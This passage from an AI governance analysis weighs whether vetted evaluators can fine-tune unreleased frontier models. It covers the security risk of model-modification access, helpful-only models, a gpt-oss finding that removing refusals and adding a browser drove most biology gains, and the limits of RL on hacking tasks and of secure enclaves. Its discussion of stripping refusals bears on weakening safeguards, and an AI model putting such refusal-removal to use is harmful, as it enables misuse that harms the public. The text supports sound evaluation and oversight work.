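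However, the precedent Charnock and colleagues give for fine-tuning is a public service, so it isn't evidence about unfiltered training on an unreleased model. They acknowledge relying on public information, so private examples may exist, but they identify no case in which an evaluator received this access.

Their view of the security risk seems to conflict with the RUSI matrix, which rates permission to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access. Much of the conflict disappears if the evaluator trains a separate copy that can't affect other users and never leaves the developer's servers. The main remaining danger is that someone uses the copy to cause harm, which is also a danger with a helpful-only model.

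A developer that already trusts an evaluator with a helpful-only model adds only limited risk by also allowing supervised fine-tuning. Training could still make the model more capable, though in OpenAI's gpt-oss study most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. A more capable model might gain more from the same training.

Supervised fine-tuning by a few vetted evaluators therefore looks feasible now, as long as they can show the developer their training data. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks looks less feasible, because a model may make thousands of attempts during training and the test environment has to contain every one. Fine-tuning looks least feasible for government evaluators whose training examples are secret. They can't upload these to a company's API, and no one has yet shown that the enclaves that might protect them work for training a leading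 model.
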